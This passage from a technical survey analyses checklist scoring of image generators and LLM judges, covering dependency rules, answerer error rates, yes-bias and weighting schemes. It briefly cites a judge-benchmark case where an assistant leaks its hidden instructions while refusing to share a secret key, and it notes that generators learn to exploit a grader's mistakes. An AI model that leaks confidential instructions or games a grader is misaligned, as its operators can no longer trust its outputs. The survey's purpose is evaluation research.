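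This evidence avoids the circularity in DSG's match figures because the judge compared whole images. But the effect is modest, 4.2 points from an even split, and the judge was a model. A second comparison in the same paper is less informative. A checklist reward with dependencies beat RubricRL, which uses a flat list of questions, 54.0% of the time. But the checklist had about 29 questions per prompt, while RubricRL had about ten, and the extra questions could explain the win.

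A dependency-aware checklist may help training more than ranking, because a generator can learn to exploit marks given in error. If a blue car gets the mark for a blue motorcycle, training does less to push the generator toward drawing the motorcycle. Ban, Hsu and colleagues kept the checklist when they trained stronger generators later in 2026.

### Can better questions replace the graph?

Ramos and colleagues argue that questions written directly from the prompt keep enough context to make a dependency graph unnecessary. Their experiments don't test this, because they never add a graph to DEPICT's own questions.

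The argument also leaves out the answerer's mistakes. More context can fix a vague question such as "is the someone happy?", but "Is the motorcycle blue?" is already clear, and an answerer may still say yes when there is no motorcycle. Asking "Is there a blue motorcycle?" would make that mistake less likely. However, atomic checklists are supposed to avoid such compound questions, and splitting this one in two makes the question about color depend on whether there is a motorcycle.

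DEPICT is partly protected in another way, because half of its final score comes from one question about the whole prompt. If the missing motorcycle brings the score on that question close to zero, a checklist score of 0.80 becomes a final score of about 0.40, the same as with DSG's rule. However, an image with a red motorcycle doesn't match the whole prompt either. If it also scores close to zero on that question, both images get about 0.40, and the final score again doesn't distinguish a wrong colour from a missing motorcycle.

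Current answerers probably contradict themselves less than the models of 2023 did, which weakens the case for a graph. It would be easy to test directly whether a graph helps by adding the arrows to DEPICT's questions and comparing the results.

### Missing information in written texts

INFOBENCH has no dependency graph, but it follows Russell in answering "no" when the information a question asks about is missing. The instructions to GPT-4 give the example of a text with only one sentence, for which the answer to "Is the second sentence in the generated text a compound sentence?" is "no".

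Qin and colleagues also ask the questions one after another in a single conversation, so GPT-4 has its earlier answers in its context. They found that this worked better than asking all the questions at once or each one separately, though they give no figures for the comparison. If GPT-4 has just answered that the hotel text has no summary, it is less likely to answer that the summary has two sentences. But a mistaken answer also stays in the context and can cause errors on later questions, much as a wrong "no" in a graph can affect the questions that depend on it.

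GPT-4 still gives credit when a prerequisite is missing. One instruction is to suggest five first-date ideas for different interests and budgets, with an estimated cost for each. The response gives no estimates, but GPT-4 answered yes when asked whether the ideas cater to different budget ranges. Qin and colleagues count this as an error, which is debatable because the response describes a picnic as budget-friendly and a cooking class as more expensive. It is often harder to tell whether a text contains the necessary information than whether a picture contains a motorcycle.

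### ComplexBench: sequences and branches

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, put explicit dependencies into a text benchmark. ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions and 5,306 handwritten yes/no questions. Its dependencies come from two kinds of structure:

- A *chain* is a series of tasks to complete in order. All questions about one task depend on the questions about the task before it.
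- A *selection* gives different instructions for different conditions. All questions about a branch depend on whether the response chose the correct branch.

One selection instruction asks for an introduction to a painting, in English if the painting contains an animal and in Chinese otherwise. The painting is the *Mona Lisa*, which contains no animal, so a response that follows the English branch fails every question about the Chinese branch, however well it is written.

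Let *r*_q be 1 if question *q* gets a yes on its own and 0 if it doesn't. The final result is

*r*′_q = *r*_q ∧ (*r*_p for every question *p* that *q* depends on),

where ∧ means "and". The benchmark score is then the DRFR of these final results.

The rule for selections fits Cho and colleagues' definition fairly well, but the rule for chains is much broader. A chain about the *Mona Lisa* requires the year it was created, then the background, then its impact. If the year is wrong, the rule fails the questions about the next task, even though a reader can still judge the account of the painting's impact.

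The hotel instruction is also a chain, with ten reviews followed by a summary. Suppose one review is too long and everything else is correct. INFOBENCH gives the text 7/8, or 0.875. Under the chain rule, the overlong review also fails all three questions about the summary, and the score falls to 4/8, or 0.50. This seems too harsh, since one extra sentence in a review hardly affects the summary. The definition of dependency would support fewer arrows, from "Does a summary follow the reviews?" to the two questions about its length and content.

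Even so, the dependencies improved agreement with people. Wen and colleagues had annotators compare 500 pairs of responses and pick the better one or call a tie. Scores with dependencies agreed with the annotators on 61.4% of the pairs, compared with 57.4% for scores without them and 51.2% for a single rating from 1 to 10. The dependencies account for a difference of only 20 pairs, but the annotators were comparing whole responses, so the gain isn't built into their labels as DSG's probably is. The gain might be larger if arrows were used only where one answer really needs another.

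The rule also affects how to read the benchmark's results. GPT-4 scored 0.881 on instructions whose requirements simply apply together, 0.766 on chains and 0.765 on selections. Wen and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of complex structures, but some of it must come from the scoring rule, because only chains and selections have dependencies that can turn a yes into a no.

### Softer rules

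A scorer can also reduce the credit for a dependent question without removing it. *LsrIF* (2026), a method for training language models on structured instructions, multiplies the credit for each step in a sequence by λ^*f*, where *f* is the number of earlier steps that failed and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, a step keeps half its credit after one earlier failure and a quarter after two. The rule becomes as strict as ComplexBench's as λ approaches 0, and the order of the steps stops affecting the score as λ approaches 1. With partial credit, a mistaken "no" early in the sequence lowers the score less, but a response can again earn something for a step that makes no sense without the earlier one.

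In *LsrIF*, by contrast, requirements in a branch that doesn't apply don't affect the score. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) draws a similar distinction for the lists of criteria used in training. A core criterion can be a prerequisite for others, as when a response has to state the evidence correctly before it can get credit for using it with nuance. An applicability criterion determines whether another criterion is relevant. For instance, a warning about medical uncertainty matters most if the response gives clinical advice.

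This distinction suggests when to use each treatment. The prompt asks for a motorcycle, so an image without one should fail the question about its colour. No one asked for medical advice in the hotel text, so the evaluation should leave out a question about medical warnings.

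## Errors in the answers

The answer to a sound question, such as "Is the motorcycle blue?", can still be wrong. The image's score will be too low if the answer is no for a blue motorcycle in dim light, and too high if the answer is yes for a red one.

Two rates describe these mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of questions whose correct answer is yes that the answerer gets right, and specificity is the same share for questions whose correct answer is no. An answerer that always says yes has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

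### The image's fault or the answerer's

People can find out why an image failed a question by answering the question themselves. Hu and colleagues collected human answers to 1,029 TIFA questions about 126 images. Two people answered each question, and a third was added if they disagreed. The five VQA models tested matched these answers on 76.1% to 84.5% of the questions, and the best, mPLUG, became TIFA's default.

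Hu and colleagues then attributed each failure to the image if people also gave an unexpected answer, or to the VQA model if people gave the expected one. mPLUG, one such model, caused less than a quarter of the failures when it answered the questions.

That sounds reassuring, but the sorting starts from failed questions, so it can't find images that passed by mistake. Suppose a quarter of all mPLUG's answers were failures. Its own mistakes would then account for at most about 6 failures per 100 answers, yet it disagreed with people on 15.5 per 100. Most of the remaining disagreements would have to be undeserved passes. (A few could be multiple-choice questions on which the model and the people gave different unexpected answers.)

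Real photographs provide another way to check the answers, since a photo should satisfy nearly every question drawn from its own caption. *What makes a good metric?* (Ross, Hall et al., 2024) found that photos from the COCO dataset scored only 83.0% on TIFA and 79.2% on DSG. Images from one generator scored higher, at 85.3% and 81.5%. Some of the photos' lost points come from careless captions and faulty questions, so these scores don't measure the answerer's error rate alone.

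### What the answerers of 2023 got wrong

PaLI, the best of the three VQA models that Cho and colleagues tested, matched people's answers on 73.8% of DSG's questions, but the results varied greatly by question type. The yes rates in this table are averages over three image generators.

| Question about | PaLI matches people | People answer yes | PaLI answers yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole object | 82.6% | 71.3% | 83.7% |
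| Colour | 83.6% | 74.7% | 83.8% |
| Position | 78.3% | 53.6% | 68.4% |
| Count | 67.4% | 47.5% | 77.0% |
| Style | 21.1% | 16.0% | 80.3% |
| Written text | 13.7% | 3.3% | 71.2% |

The style figure partly reflects questions that no one can settle, but the text figure reflects PaLI's failure to read text. The generators almost never spelled the words correctly, yet PaLI nearly always answered yes if the image contained any text. Some disagreements were subtler. When a prompt asked for a sign with the words "no dogs", for example, people took the question to mean that the sign should have only those words.

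The 13.7% match rate is hard to reconcile with the other two figures in its row. If people answer yes 3.3% of the time and PaLI 71.2%, they must agree on "no" for at least a quarter of the questions. A caption in the paper gives a match rate of about 30%. The discrepancy may arise because the yes rates and match rates use different averages. Both match rates are below the 50% expected from random guessing.

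### Object detectors and text readers

VPEval, another evaluation method from 2023, uses specialized tools to answer some questions. For "Are there five Halloween banners?", an object detector draws a box around each banner it finds, and the answer is yes if there are exactly five boxes. For "Do the letters say 'Contour'?", a text reader extracts the text from the image, and the answer is yes if that text includes the word.

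Cho and colleagues tried both tools with DSG's questions. On prompts that ask for written text, the text reader raised agreement with people by 4.2 to 6.5 points, depending on the VQA model it assisted. PaLI's agreement rose from 60.3% to 66.8%. These figures start far above 13.7% because the same prompts also produce questions about objects, colours and other things. On counting prompts, the object detector lowered agreement by 1.2 to 1.6 points. It can miss a banner or count the same one twice.

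### How wrong answers change a score

If the answerer's two rates are known, its effect on a score is simple to calculate:

observed yes rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

The first term counts the earned marks that the answerer grants, and the second counts the unearned ones. Take an answerer with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.45. A generator that gets 60% of the details right scores

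0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.79,

and one that gets 70% right scores 0.83. Both scores are too high, and a real difference of ten points has shrunk to four. In general,

observed gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

so this answerer preserves 40% of any gap.

Cho and colleagues' results for whole generators show the same pattern:

| Generator | Yes answers from people | Yes answers from PaLI |
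|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 59.1% | 80.5% |
| MUSE | 63.1% | 83.4% |
| Imagen | 66.2% | 83.9% |
| Gap between first and last row | 7.1 points | 3.4 points |

The paper doesn't give PaLI's sensitivity and specificity, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. Averaged over the three generators, people answered yes to 62.8% of the questions, PaLI answered yes to 82.6%, and the two matched on 73.8%. If both answered yes to a share *y* of the questions, then both answered no to 1 − 0.628 − 0.826 + *y*. These two shares add up to 0.738, so *y* is about 0.596 and the share where both answered no is about 0.142. PaLI's sensitivity was therefore about 0.596/0.628, or 0.95, and its specificity about 0.142/0.372, or 0.38, which means it answered yes to about 62% of the questions that people answered no to.

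An error that affects every generator equally does little harm to rankings, because it shrinks the gaps between scores without changing their order. PaLI's errors were sometimes uneven. On prompts that defy common sense, such as the man riding a jet ski through the desert, people's answers put Imagen ten points ahead of Stable Diffusion (79.6% against 69.6%), while PaLI's answers put it slightly behind (82.8% against 84.4%). The formula can't produce that reversal if sensitivity and specificity are the same for both generators, unless the answerer is worse than chance. PaLI must have had different error rates on the two sets of images, and rescaling the scores can't correct that.

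### The bias toward yes

Earlier research had found that VQA models answer yes too often. Ross and colleagues point out that checklists are poor at detecting this bias, because the expected answer is almost always yes. When they generated questions from COCO captions with three methods, yes was the expected answer to 99.7% of TIFA's yes/no questions, 99.2% of VPEval's and all of DSG's. A program that always answers yes would therefore get a nearly perfect score on these questions without using the image. TIFA's multiple-choice questions had a similar flaw, since the correct choice was listed first 94% of the time.

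Ross and colleagues also replaced the VQA model with a language model that received the questions but not the image. Its scores were only slightly lower, and the researchers suggest that the visual part may not be strictly necessary. But when they gave the VQA model a random image instead of the right one, scores fell sharply, so the model was using the picture. An answerer that can't see the image also gives the same score to every image made from the same prompt, so it can't be used to compare generators. The safer conclusion is that a high score means little until someone has checked how often the answerer answers no when it should.

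Ross and colleagues inferred the bias toward yes from the earlier research and the lopsided questions, without measuring it in the answerers. The gap between PaLI's yes rates and people's is more direct evidence. One remedy Ross and colleagues propose is to include questions whose right answer is no.

### Image answerers in 2026

Ban and colleagues tested newer answering models on 100 prompts from real users, with one image per prompt from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. One person labelled all 1,810 questions, marking 1,268 yes, 505 no and 37 irrelevant. Gemini-3-Flash was the most accurate at 93.0%, and Qwen3.5-27B reached 91.9%. Always answering yes would have scored about 70%. Because there was only one annotator, some of Gemini's apparent errors may be labelling mistakes.

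The improvement since 2023 is mostly in specificity, which was between 0.81 and 0.85 for these two models. A third model, Qwen3-VL-32B, still had the old problem, with a specificity of only 0.49 and a rate of yes answers about 11 points higher than the person's. One test prompt describes the Hindu god Vishnu with eight arms, each hand holding a particular object or making a particular gesture. Qwen3-VL-32B answered yes for several of these details when the person and the stronger models answered no.

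In the formula, 0.97 and 0.83 are realistic values for a current answerer. A true rate of 60% then gives a score of 65%, and 70% gives 73%, so a ten-point difference in the true rate becomes an eight-point difference in the score. The two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of about 85%, with scores too high below that rate and too low above it.

Correcting the scores on Ban and colleagues' benchmark of long prompts would leave the best system's 0.855 about the same and lower the worst system's 0.523 to about 0.44. The correction is rough, because the two rates come from one generator and easier prompts, and because it ignores the benchmark's rule about dependent questions. Still, it suggests that the weakest systems are further behind than the leaderboard shows.

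### Answerers for written text

In INFOBENCH (Qin et al., 2024), GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 89% of the questions, while crowd workers agreed with them on 84%. That made GPT-4 a reasonable replacement for crowd workers, but the 89% somewhat overstates how well it judged, because the right answer to most of the questions was yes.

*IF-RewardBench* avoids this problem by reporting accuracy on violations separately. It has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses written by 16 models. At least two people checked most responses against each requirement, and scripts from the source benchmark checked the rest. The responses met 74.6% of the requirements.

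The benchmark gives each judge model two F1 scores, one for violations and one for followed requirements. The violation score combines the share of reported violations that are real with the share of real violations that the judge reports, and the other score works the same way. A separate group of people provided the human baseline. The last row below is a rough calculation from the 74.6%.

| Judge | F1, followed | F1, violated |
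|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.845 | 0.335 |
| Always yes | about 0.85 | 0 |

In the first column, Llama scores about the same as an answerer that never reads the text. The second column shows how much worse the weaker models are at noticing a fault. Even humans score well below 1, so some violations are easy to overlook. Judges did better on numbers and format than on style and requirements tied to a social situation, where people also find it harder to agree.

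The hardest texts to check are transcripts of AI agents at work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,458 checks, each asking whether an output meets one requirement. There are 1,615 checks on research reports, which average 7,100 tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). The other 843 are on coding sessions, which average 49,400 tokens and include tool calls, failed attempts and repairs. Two groups of people labelled every check independently and agreed on 90.4% of them, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The researchers had already removed the roughly 6% of requirements that were too vague to verify.

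Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for a judge that always answers yes. On the reports, the best of 18 models was Gemini 3.1 Pro at 94.7%, while human annotators averaged 94.5% against the final labels. On the coding sessions, the best was GPT-5.4 at 89.4%, while annotators averaged 90.5%. The best models were therefore about as reliable as one careful person. By the gap formula, these two judges would preserve roughly 89% and 79% of a true difference, respectively. Stronger models have come out since both benchmarks appeared, so the best current judges probably make fewer mistakes.

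Peng and colleagues read the wrong answers and found two common faults. Some judges accept partial evidence as if it met the whole requirement, so they would pass the hotel text when only nine of its ten reviews are one sentence long. Others add conditions that the requirement doesn't contain, such as a particular wording.

In one example adapted from the benchmark, a user asks an assistant to paste a secret key. The assistant refuses but cites an internal rule it was supposed to keep hidden. The judge was asked whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. It wrongly answered yes because the assistant had refused to reveal the key. Refusing was good behaviour, but it didn't show that the assistant had kept its instructions hidden.

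Telling a model to "be strict" does not reliably reduce errors. On coding sessions, a stricter prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points but lowered the score of Kimi K2.6, a stronger model, by 9.2 points.

### One call or many

A user can send the answering model the whole checklist at once or make a separate call for each question. A single call is much cheaper, especially with 30 questions per image, but it divides the model's attention and lets one answer influence the next.

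For images, asking all the questions in a single call seems to be fine. Ban and colleagues compared this with separate calls and found the single call slightly more accurate for every model family, by at most 1.7 points. But the two methods gave the same answer to only 93.8% of the questions on average, so about one answer in 16 depended on how the question was sent. That share is nearly as large as the best model's error rate.

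Gemini-3-Flash gave different answers about the Vishnu image when asked everything in a single call. When asked each question separately, it answered that Vishnu did not have exactly eight arms, but also that four arms extended from each shoulder. When asked everything at once, it answered no to all three questions, which is at least consistent. However, in the same call it said there was no peepal tree, although it had said there was one when asked separately.

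Batching several checks into one call can lower accuracy on long transcripts. Peng and colleagues compared single checks with batches, using six models and a fifth of their benchmark. Batching made little consistent difference on the research reports, but on the coding sessions every model lost accuracy once a call to the judge contained four or five checks, often by more than ten points. The evidence for one requirement may be spread over dozens of tool calls, and a batched judge has to search for several sets of evidence at once. Making a separate call for each check is therefore worth the cost on transcripts like these.

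### A second answerer

Wrong answers do the most harm in training, where a generator can learn to exploit them. If the answerer accepts any scribble as correctly spelled text, the generator's score can rise even though its spelling hasn't improved. Checking the trained generator with the same answerer would repeat the error, and checking it with a second answerer helps only if that answerer makes different mistakes.

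There is some evidence that leading models make different errors. Peng and colleagues compared the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found an average overlap of 16.1% on the research reports and 20.6% on the coding sessions. The errors aren't fully independent, though. If the overlap is the share of two models' combined errors that both made, two judges that each err 8% of the time would overlap by only about 4% by chance. Some questions must be hard for all the models, and a second model offers less protection on those.

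Asking the same model several times and taking the majority answer is a weaker check, because voting averages out random errors but not those the model makes consistently. In the same study, most of the gain came within three to five votes.

Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Qwen3.5-27B answering the questions, then scored its images with Gemini-3-Flash. On their hard benchmark, the score rose from 0.328 to 0.405, so the model had learned more than how to get high scores from Qwen. They also collected 1,899 human votes on pairs of images. People preferred the trained model's images in 64.1% of the comparisons with six other models, and in 55.9% of those with the original model. These votes matter because Gemini-3-Flash wasn't a fully independent check, since another Gemini model had written the training questions.

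The benchmark's own leaderboard has been checked less rigorously. The researchers tried a second question writer but kept Gemini-3-Flash as the answerer, and the top-ranked system on the main leaderboard is also a Gemini model. That doesn't mean the ranking is biased, but using an answerer from another company would be a useful test.

*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains its generators with a critic, Qwen3-VL-32B, which finds the mistake in an image and writes a corrected prompt. The benchmark's standard judge is also a Qwen model, so the two could share blind spots. To guard against this, the study adds a judge from a different family, InternVL3.5-38B, and a separate benchmark that relies on an object detector.

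The same study shows how easily a generator learns a critic's biases. The researchers told the critic to add warm sunset light to every corrected prompt, then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with two existing methods. The share of its images with sunsets rose from 2.2% to over 80%. A second answerer using the same checklist wouldn't have detected these unrequested additions, so the researchers had to test for them separately.

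## Combining the answers into one score

Two graders can agree on every answer and still rank two models differently if they combine the answers differently. Suppose a benchmark has two instructions, one with 2 requirements and one with 8. Model A meets 2 requirements of the first and 4 of the second, while Model B meets 1 and 7. Model B ranks higher if the score is the share of all requirements met (80% to 60%), but Model A ranks higher if the score is the average of the shares met for each instruction (75% to about 69%).

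| Rule | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all the requirements | 6/10 = 0.60 | 8/10 = 0.80 | B |
| Average the share for each instruction | (1 + 0.50)/2 = 0.75 | (0.50 + 0.875)/2 = 0.69 | A |
| Count only instructions met in full | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0/2 = 0 | A |

DRFR uses the first rule, so the long instruction supplies 80% of the score. TIFA uses the second, which gives every request equal weight, so a requirement in the short instruction counts four times as much as one in the long instruction. All-or-nothing scoring gives a text that meets seven of eight requirements the same score as a text that meets none.

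### Pooling favours long checklists

Pooling and averaging give the same result if every checklist has the same length, but INFOBENCH's checklists vary in length. Its hard set has about half of the instructions but 69% of the requirements, so it largely determines the overall DRFR.

The published ranking depends on how the easy and hard sets are combined. In Qin and colleagues' results, Claude 2.1 came last of six models on the easy set (82.9%) and second on the hard set (87.9%). Pooling the sets puts it third overall, but if they counted equally it would be fifth, falling behind Gemini Pro and Llama 2 70B.

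Someone who cares mostly about demanding instructions may prefer the pooled ranking. But pooling makes an instruction's weight depend partly on how finely the question writer splits it. Asking about the length of each hotel review separately would roughly double the hotel instruction's influence on DRFR, but wouldn't change its influence on an average of per-instruction shares. Qin and colleagues themselves use per-instruction shares when they compare checklists with 1-to-5 ratings.

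### All or nothing

If a model meets each requirement with probability *p*, independently of the others, it meets all *k* of them with probability *p*ᵏ. With *p* = 0.9, that is 0.59 for five requirements and 0.35 for ten. An all-or-nothing score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the checklists are.

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) used human raters to measure both kinds of score in *GenEval 2*, a benchmark they built because image generators had nearly solved its predecessor, GenEval. It has 800 prompts made from templates, each with three to ten "atoms", where an atom is one object, attribute, count or relation. For example, "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven atoms. The raters marked each atom as right or wrong, and a prompt counted as correct only if all its atoms were right.

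Qwen-Image did best, using prompts that GPT-4o had expanded. It got 85.3% of the atoms right but only 35.8% of the prompts fully right. Longer prompts were much harder. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, working from the original prompts, got 58% of the three-atom prompts fully right and 4% of the ten-atom ones.

The choice of measure also reversed the ranking of one pair of generators. On the original prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large beat Flux.1-dev on atoms (67.8% to 67.0%) but lost to it on whole prompts (14.3% to 15.3%). People labelled half of the 800 prompts, so the one-point difference on whole prompts amounts to four images, far too few to show that either generator is better.

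All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies the answerer's mistakes. Suppose an answerer correctly answers yes for 97% of the details that are present, which is realistic for a good current model, and its mistakes are independent. A perfect image then passes 97% of the questions on average, however long the checklist, but it passes all of them only 86% of the time with five questions and 58% of the time with eighteen.

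*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) uses a strict rule of this kind to decide when an image is finished. The system keeps editing or redrawing the image until every requirement passes or the budget runs out, although a second model can sometimes overrule the checks. In an audit of a sample of the checks by GPT-5.6 Sol, the system confirmed only an estimated 61.8% of the requirements that images actually met, so some of the redrawing must be unnecessary.

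### Averaging probabilities

A yes/no answer hides how sure the answerer was. Kamath and colleagues keep that information in a method called Soft-TIFA. It asks one question per atom, using templates so that no atom goes missing, and records the probability that the answerer, Qwen3-VL-8B, gives to the expected answer. It then combines the *N* probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N in one of two ways:

arithmetic mean = (*p*₁ + … + *p*_N)/*N*

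geometric mean = (*p*₁ × … × *p*_N)^(1/*N*)

In their example, Flux drew white bicycles in front of plastic cows but got both counts wrong. The answerer gave the expected answers "four" for bicycles and "three" for cows probabilities of 0.00000008 and 0.00000005, and gave the other five expected answers 0.99 each. The arithmetic mean is 0.71, about the same as the share of questions the image passed, 5/7. The geometric mean is 0.01, because multiplying by a number close to zero makes the product very small.

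Kamath and colleagues use the arithmetic mean to estimate how many atoms are right, and the geometric mean to estimate whether the whole prompt is right. The geometric mean is only a rough estimate of whether the whole prompt is right, because it also depends on how confident the answerer is. The table below shows this for the red motorcycle, assuming the answerer gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 on each of the other four questions.

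| Probability of yes to "Is the motorcycle blue?" | Share answered yes | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

The image and the answer are the same in every row, but the geometric mean could make the image look nearly perfect or completely wrong, depending on how extreme the answerer's probabilities tend to be. Scores from different answerers are therefore hard to compare.

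The geometric mean is also more lenient on long checklists. If the questions were independent, the product of the probabilities would be the chance that everything is right, but taking the *N*th root raises that number. With one failure at 0.01 and everything else at 0.99, the geometric mean is 0.39 for five questions and 0.63 for ten. This probably helps explain why the geometric mean was higher than the share of images people judged fully correct for all eight generators that Kamath and colleagues tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, for example, scored 44.6, while people found 31.0% of its images fully correct.

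The geometric mean is better than the arithmetic mean at telling correct images from faulty ones. Kamath and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one. The geometric mean reached 94.5% and the arithmetic mean 93.0%, and the geometric mean was also ahead with three other answerers. An image counted as correct only if people had approved every atom, so the test suits a rule that penalises any single failure. The arithmetic mean might have done better if raters had given partial credit.

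The geometric mean has become a common headline figure on this benchmark. Li and colleagues (*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*) and Mun and colleagues both use it as their main measure. The choice of mean greatly affects how large an improvement appears. Single images from the generator FLUX.2-Klein score 79.06 by the arithmetic mean and 34.16 by the geometric mean. With EPIC's repeated corrections, the scores rise to 90.25 and 71.46, gains of about 11 and 37 points.

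### Giving questions different weights

All the rules so far give every question in a checklist equal weight. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) shows how this can go wrong with a question about the capital of France. One response correctly answers Paris. Another names the wrong city but adds a heading and a friendly closing, and scores higher because two minor criteria outweigh the essential one.

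A weighted sum can fix this. If *sᵢ* is 1 for a requirement that the output meets and 0 for one it doesn't, and *wᵢ* is the requirement's weight, then

score = Σ*wᵢsᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ*.

Suppose the checklist for the French question has questions only about the city, the heading and the closing. With equal weights, the correct but plain response scores 1/3 and the wrong one 2/3. If the city has a weight of 3 and the others 1 each, the correct response scores 3/5 and the wrong one 2/5. Some checklists used in training also have negative weights for things a response should avoid.

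Weighting the questions reduces, but doesn't eliminate, what *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls compensation, where a response misses a critical requirement but makes up the marks on easier ones. To rule this out, the critical requirement must have more weight than all the minor ones combined, which is more than half the score even on a checklist of eighteen questions.

Weights can reflect how certain a judgment is as well as how important the question is. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) points out that equal weights give an uncertain judgment about tone as much influence as a near-certain one about length. DEPICT's weights address a related problem by reducing the influence of questions that the prompt leaves open.

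### TOWER: weights from a tree

*TOWER* (Ziems, Zhang and Jiang, 2024) estimates each question's importance from how the questions relate to each other. GPT-4-Turbo arranges an INFOBENCH checklist as a tree, with the most basic question at the top and more specific ones below. A question's weight is 1 divided by its level, so questions on the first three levels have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

The hotel checklist could have this tree:

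| Level | Questions | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the text include hotel reviews? | 1 |
| 2 | Ten reviews; one sentence each; five positive and five negative; "CUSTOMER" and number; a summary follows | 1/2 |
| 3 | Summary is two sentences; summary captures the main points | 1/3 |

The weights add up to 25/6. The imagined hotel text has an overlong review and an overlong summary, so it loses 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6, or a fifth of the total. Its weighted score is 0.80 instead of 0.75.

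A different tree would give a different score. This one makes the summary half as important as the reviews, although the user asked for both. TOWER uses the tree only to set weights. Although the tree resembles a dependency graph, a question doesn't automatically fail when the one above it does.

#### Do people agree with the weights?

Four students who didn't know the project ranked the questions within instructions by importance. Ziems and colleagues compared these rankings with several sets of weights, using Spearman's ρ:

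| Source of the weights | Average correlation with the students |
|---|---|
| The other students | 0.74 |
| GPT-4-Turbo's tree | 0.72 |
| GPT-4-Turbo scoring importance from 1 to 5 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4-Turbo ranking the questions | 0.13 |
| DRFR's equal weights | −0.02 |

The tree did almost as well as another student. The −0.02 for DRFR, however, is not evidence against equal weights, because Spearman's ρ compares only order and equal weights don't rank the questions. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats the correlation as undefined in this case. If every question were given the average rank, the formula that Ziems and colleagues print would give exactly 0.5, not −0.02, so they presumably broke the ties arbitrarily.

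The 0.13 for direct ranking is more puzzling, because GPT-4-Turbo could sort questions into a tree that matched the students' sense of importance but was nearly useless when asked to rank them directly. Perhaps the students, like the tree, put general questions before specific ones. That would be a reasonable way to rank "Is the text a letter?" and "Is the letter warm?", but it might not show which failure would bother a user more.

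In a second test, Ziems and colleagues compared whole responses. They generated several responses to the same instructions, picked the cases where TOWER and DRFR disagreed most, and asked people which response was better. People preferred the response TOWER scored higher 68% of the time. This is better evidence than the correlations, but it comes from extreme cases, and the paper doesn't report how many there were. On ordinary responses the two scores are closer together, so the choice between them matters less.

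The weights change the ranking of models. GPT-3.5-Turbo rises from fifth of seven under DRFR (79.56) to third under TOWER (81.90), while Llama-3-70B falls from second (82.68) to fourth (79.25). Llama evidently met more of the detailed requirements but missed more of the basic ones.

### RocketEval: weights learned from labels

Another approach is to collect overall ratings of some responses and learn which questions predict them. *RocketEval* (Wei, Wen and colleagues, 2025) does this so that small, cheap models can serve as judges. GPT-4o writes five to ten questions for each request, and a small model answers each one separately. For each question, the method divides the probability of yes by the combined probability of yes and no. The basic score is the unweighted average of these values.

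The optional second step trains a predictor for each request, which takes the answers about a response and estimates its rating. The final score is a blend:

final score = (1 − α) × plain average + α × predicted rating.

The predictor gets more influence (a larger α) when the training ratings are spread over the scale, and less when they bunch together, because it can learn little from nearly identical ratings.

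For an engineering problem about a pressurized cylinder, the learned weight is 0.296 for the question about the correct radial stress and 0.069 for the question about the inner radius. Equal weighting would give each of the seven questions 0.143. The difference makes sense because the stress is part of what the user asked for, while the radius is an easy intermediate step.

The table shows what the second step adds for four of the small models. The ranking columns compare the order of 12 language models with their order on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on responses. The agreement columns show how often the scores match people's judgments of a pair of responses, whether a win or a tie. Guessing would match 33.3% of the time.

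| Answerer | Ranking ρ, plain average | Ranking ρ, with learned weights | Agreement, plain average | Agreement, with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.986 | 0.986 | 63.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.965 | 0.965 | 57.9% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.622 | 0.825 | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.357 | 0.846 | 33.6% | 41.9% |

RocketEval's best-known result, a correlation of 0.965 with Gemma-2-2B as the answerer, doesn't depend on the learned weights. The weights mainly help the weakest answerers. Plain averages of Llama-3.2-1B's answers rank the evaluated models in partly reversed order, which sensible importance weights shouldn't be able to fix. The predictor must therefore have learned something about Llama's errors, such as which of its yes answers to ignore. For the other three answerers, the weights barely change the agreement on single pairs.

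The ratings can also come from a model. In a test on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, Wei and colleagues trained the predictor on GPT-4o's ratings, so it learned GPT-4o's preferences, including any biases.

For single responses, using probabilities helped more than learning weights. When Wei and colleagues replaced the probabilities with plain yes/no answers, Gemma-2-2B's agreement with people fell from 57.9% to 49.6% and Qwen2-1.5B's from 56.2% to 31.2%. Mistral-Nemo, a larger model, lost only 0.6 points. Part of the loss may come from ties, because a short list of yes/no answers can produce only a few different scores.

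### Are weights worth the trouble?

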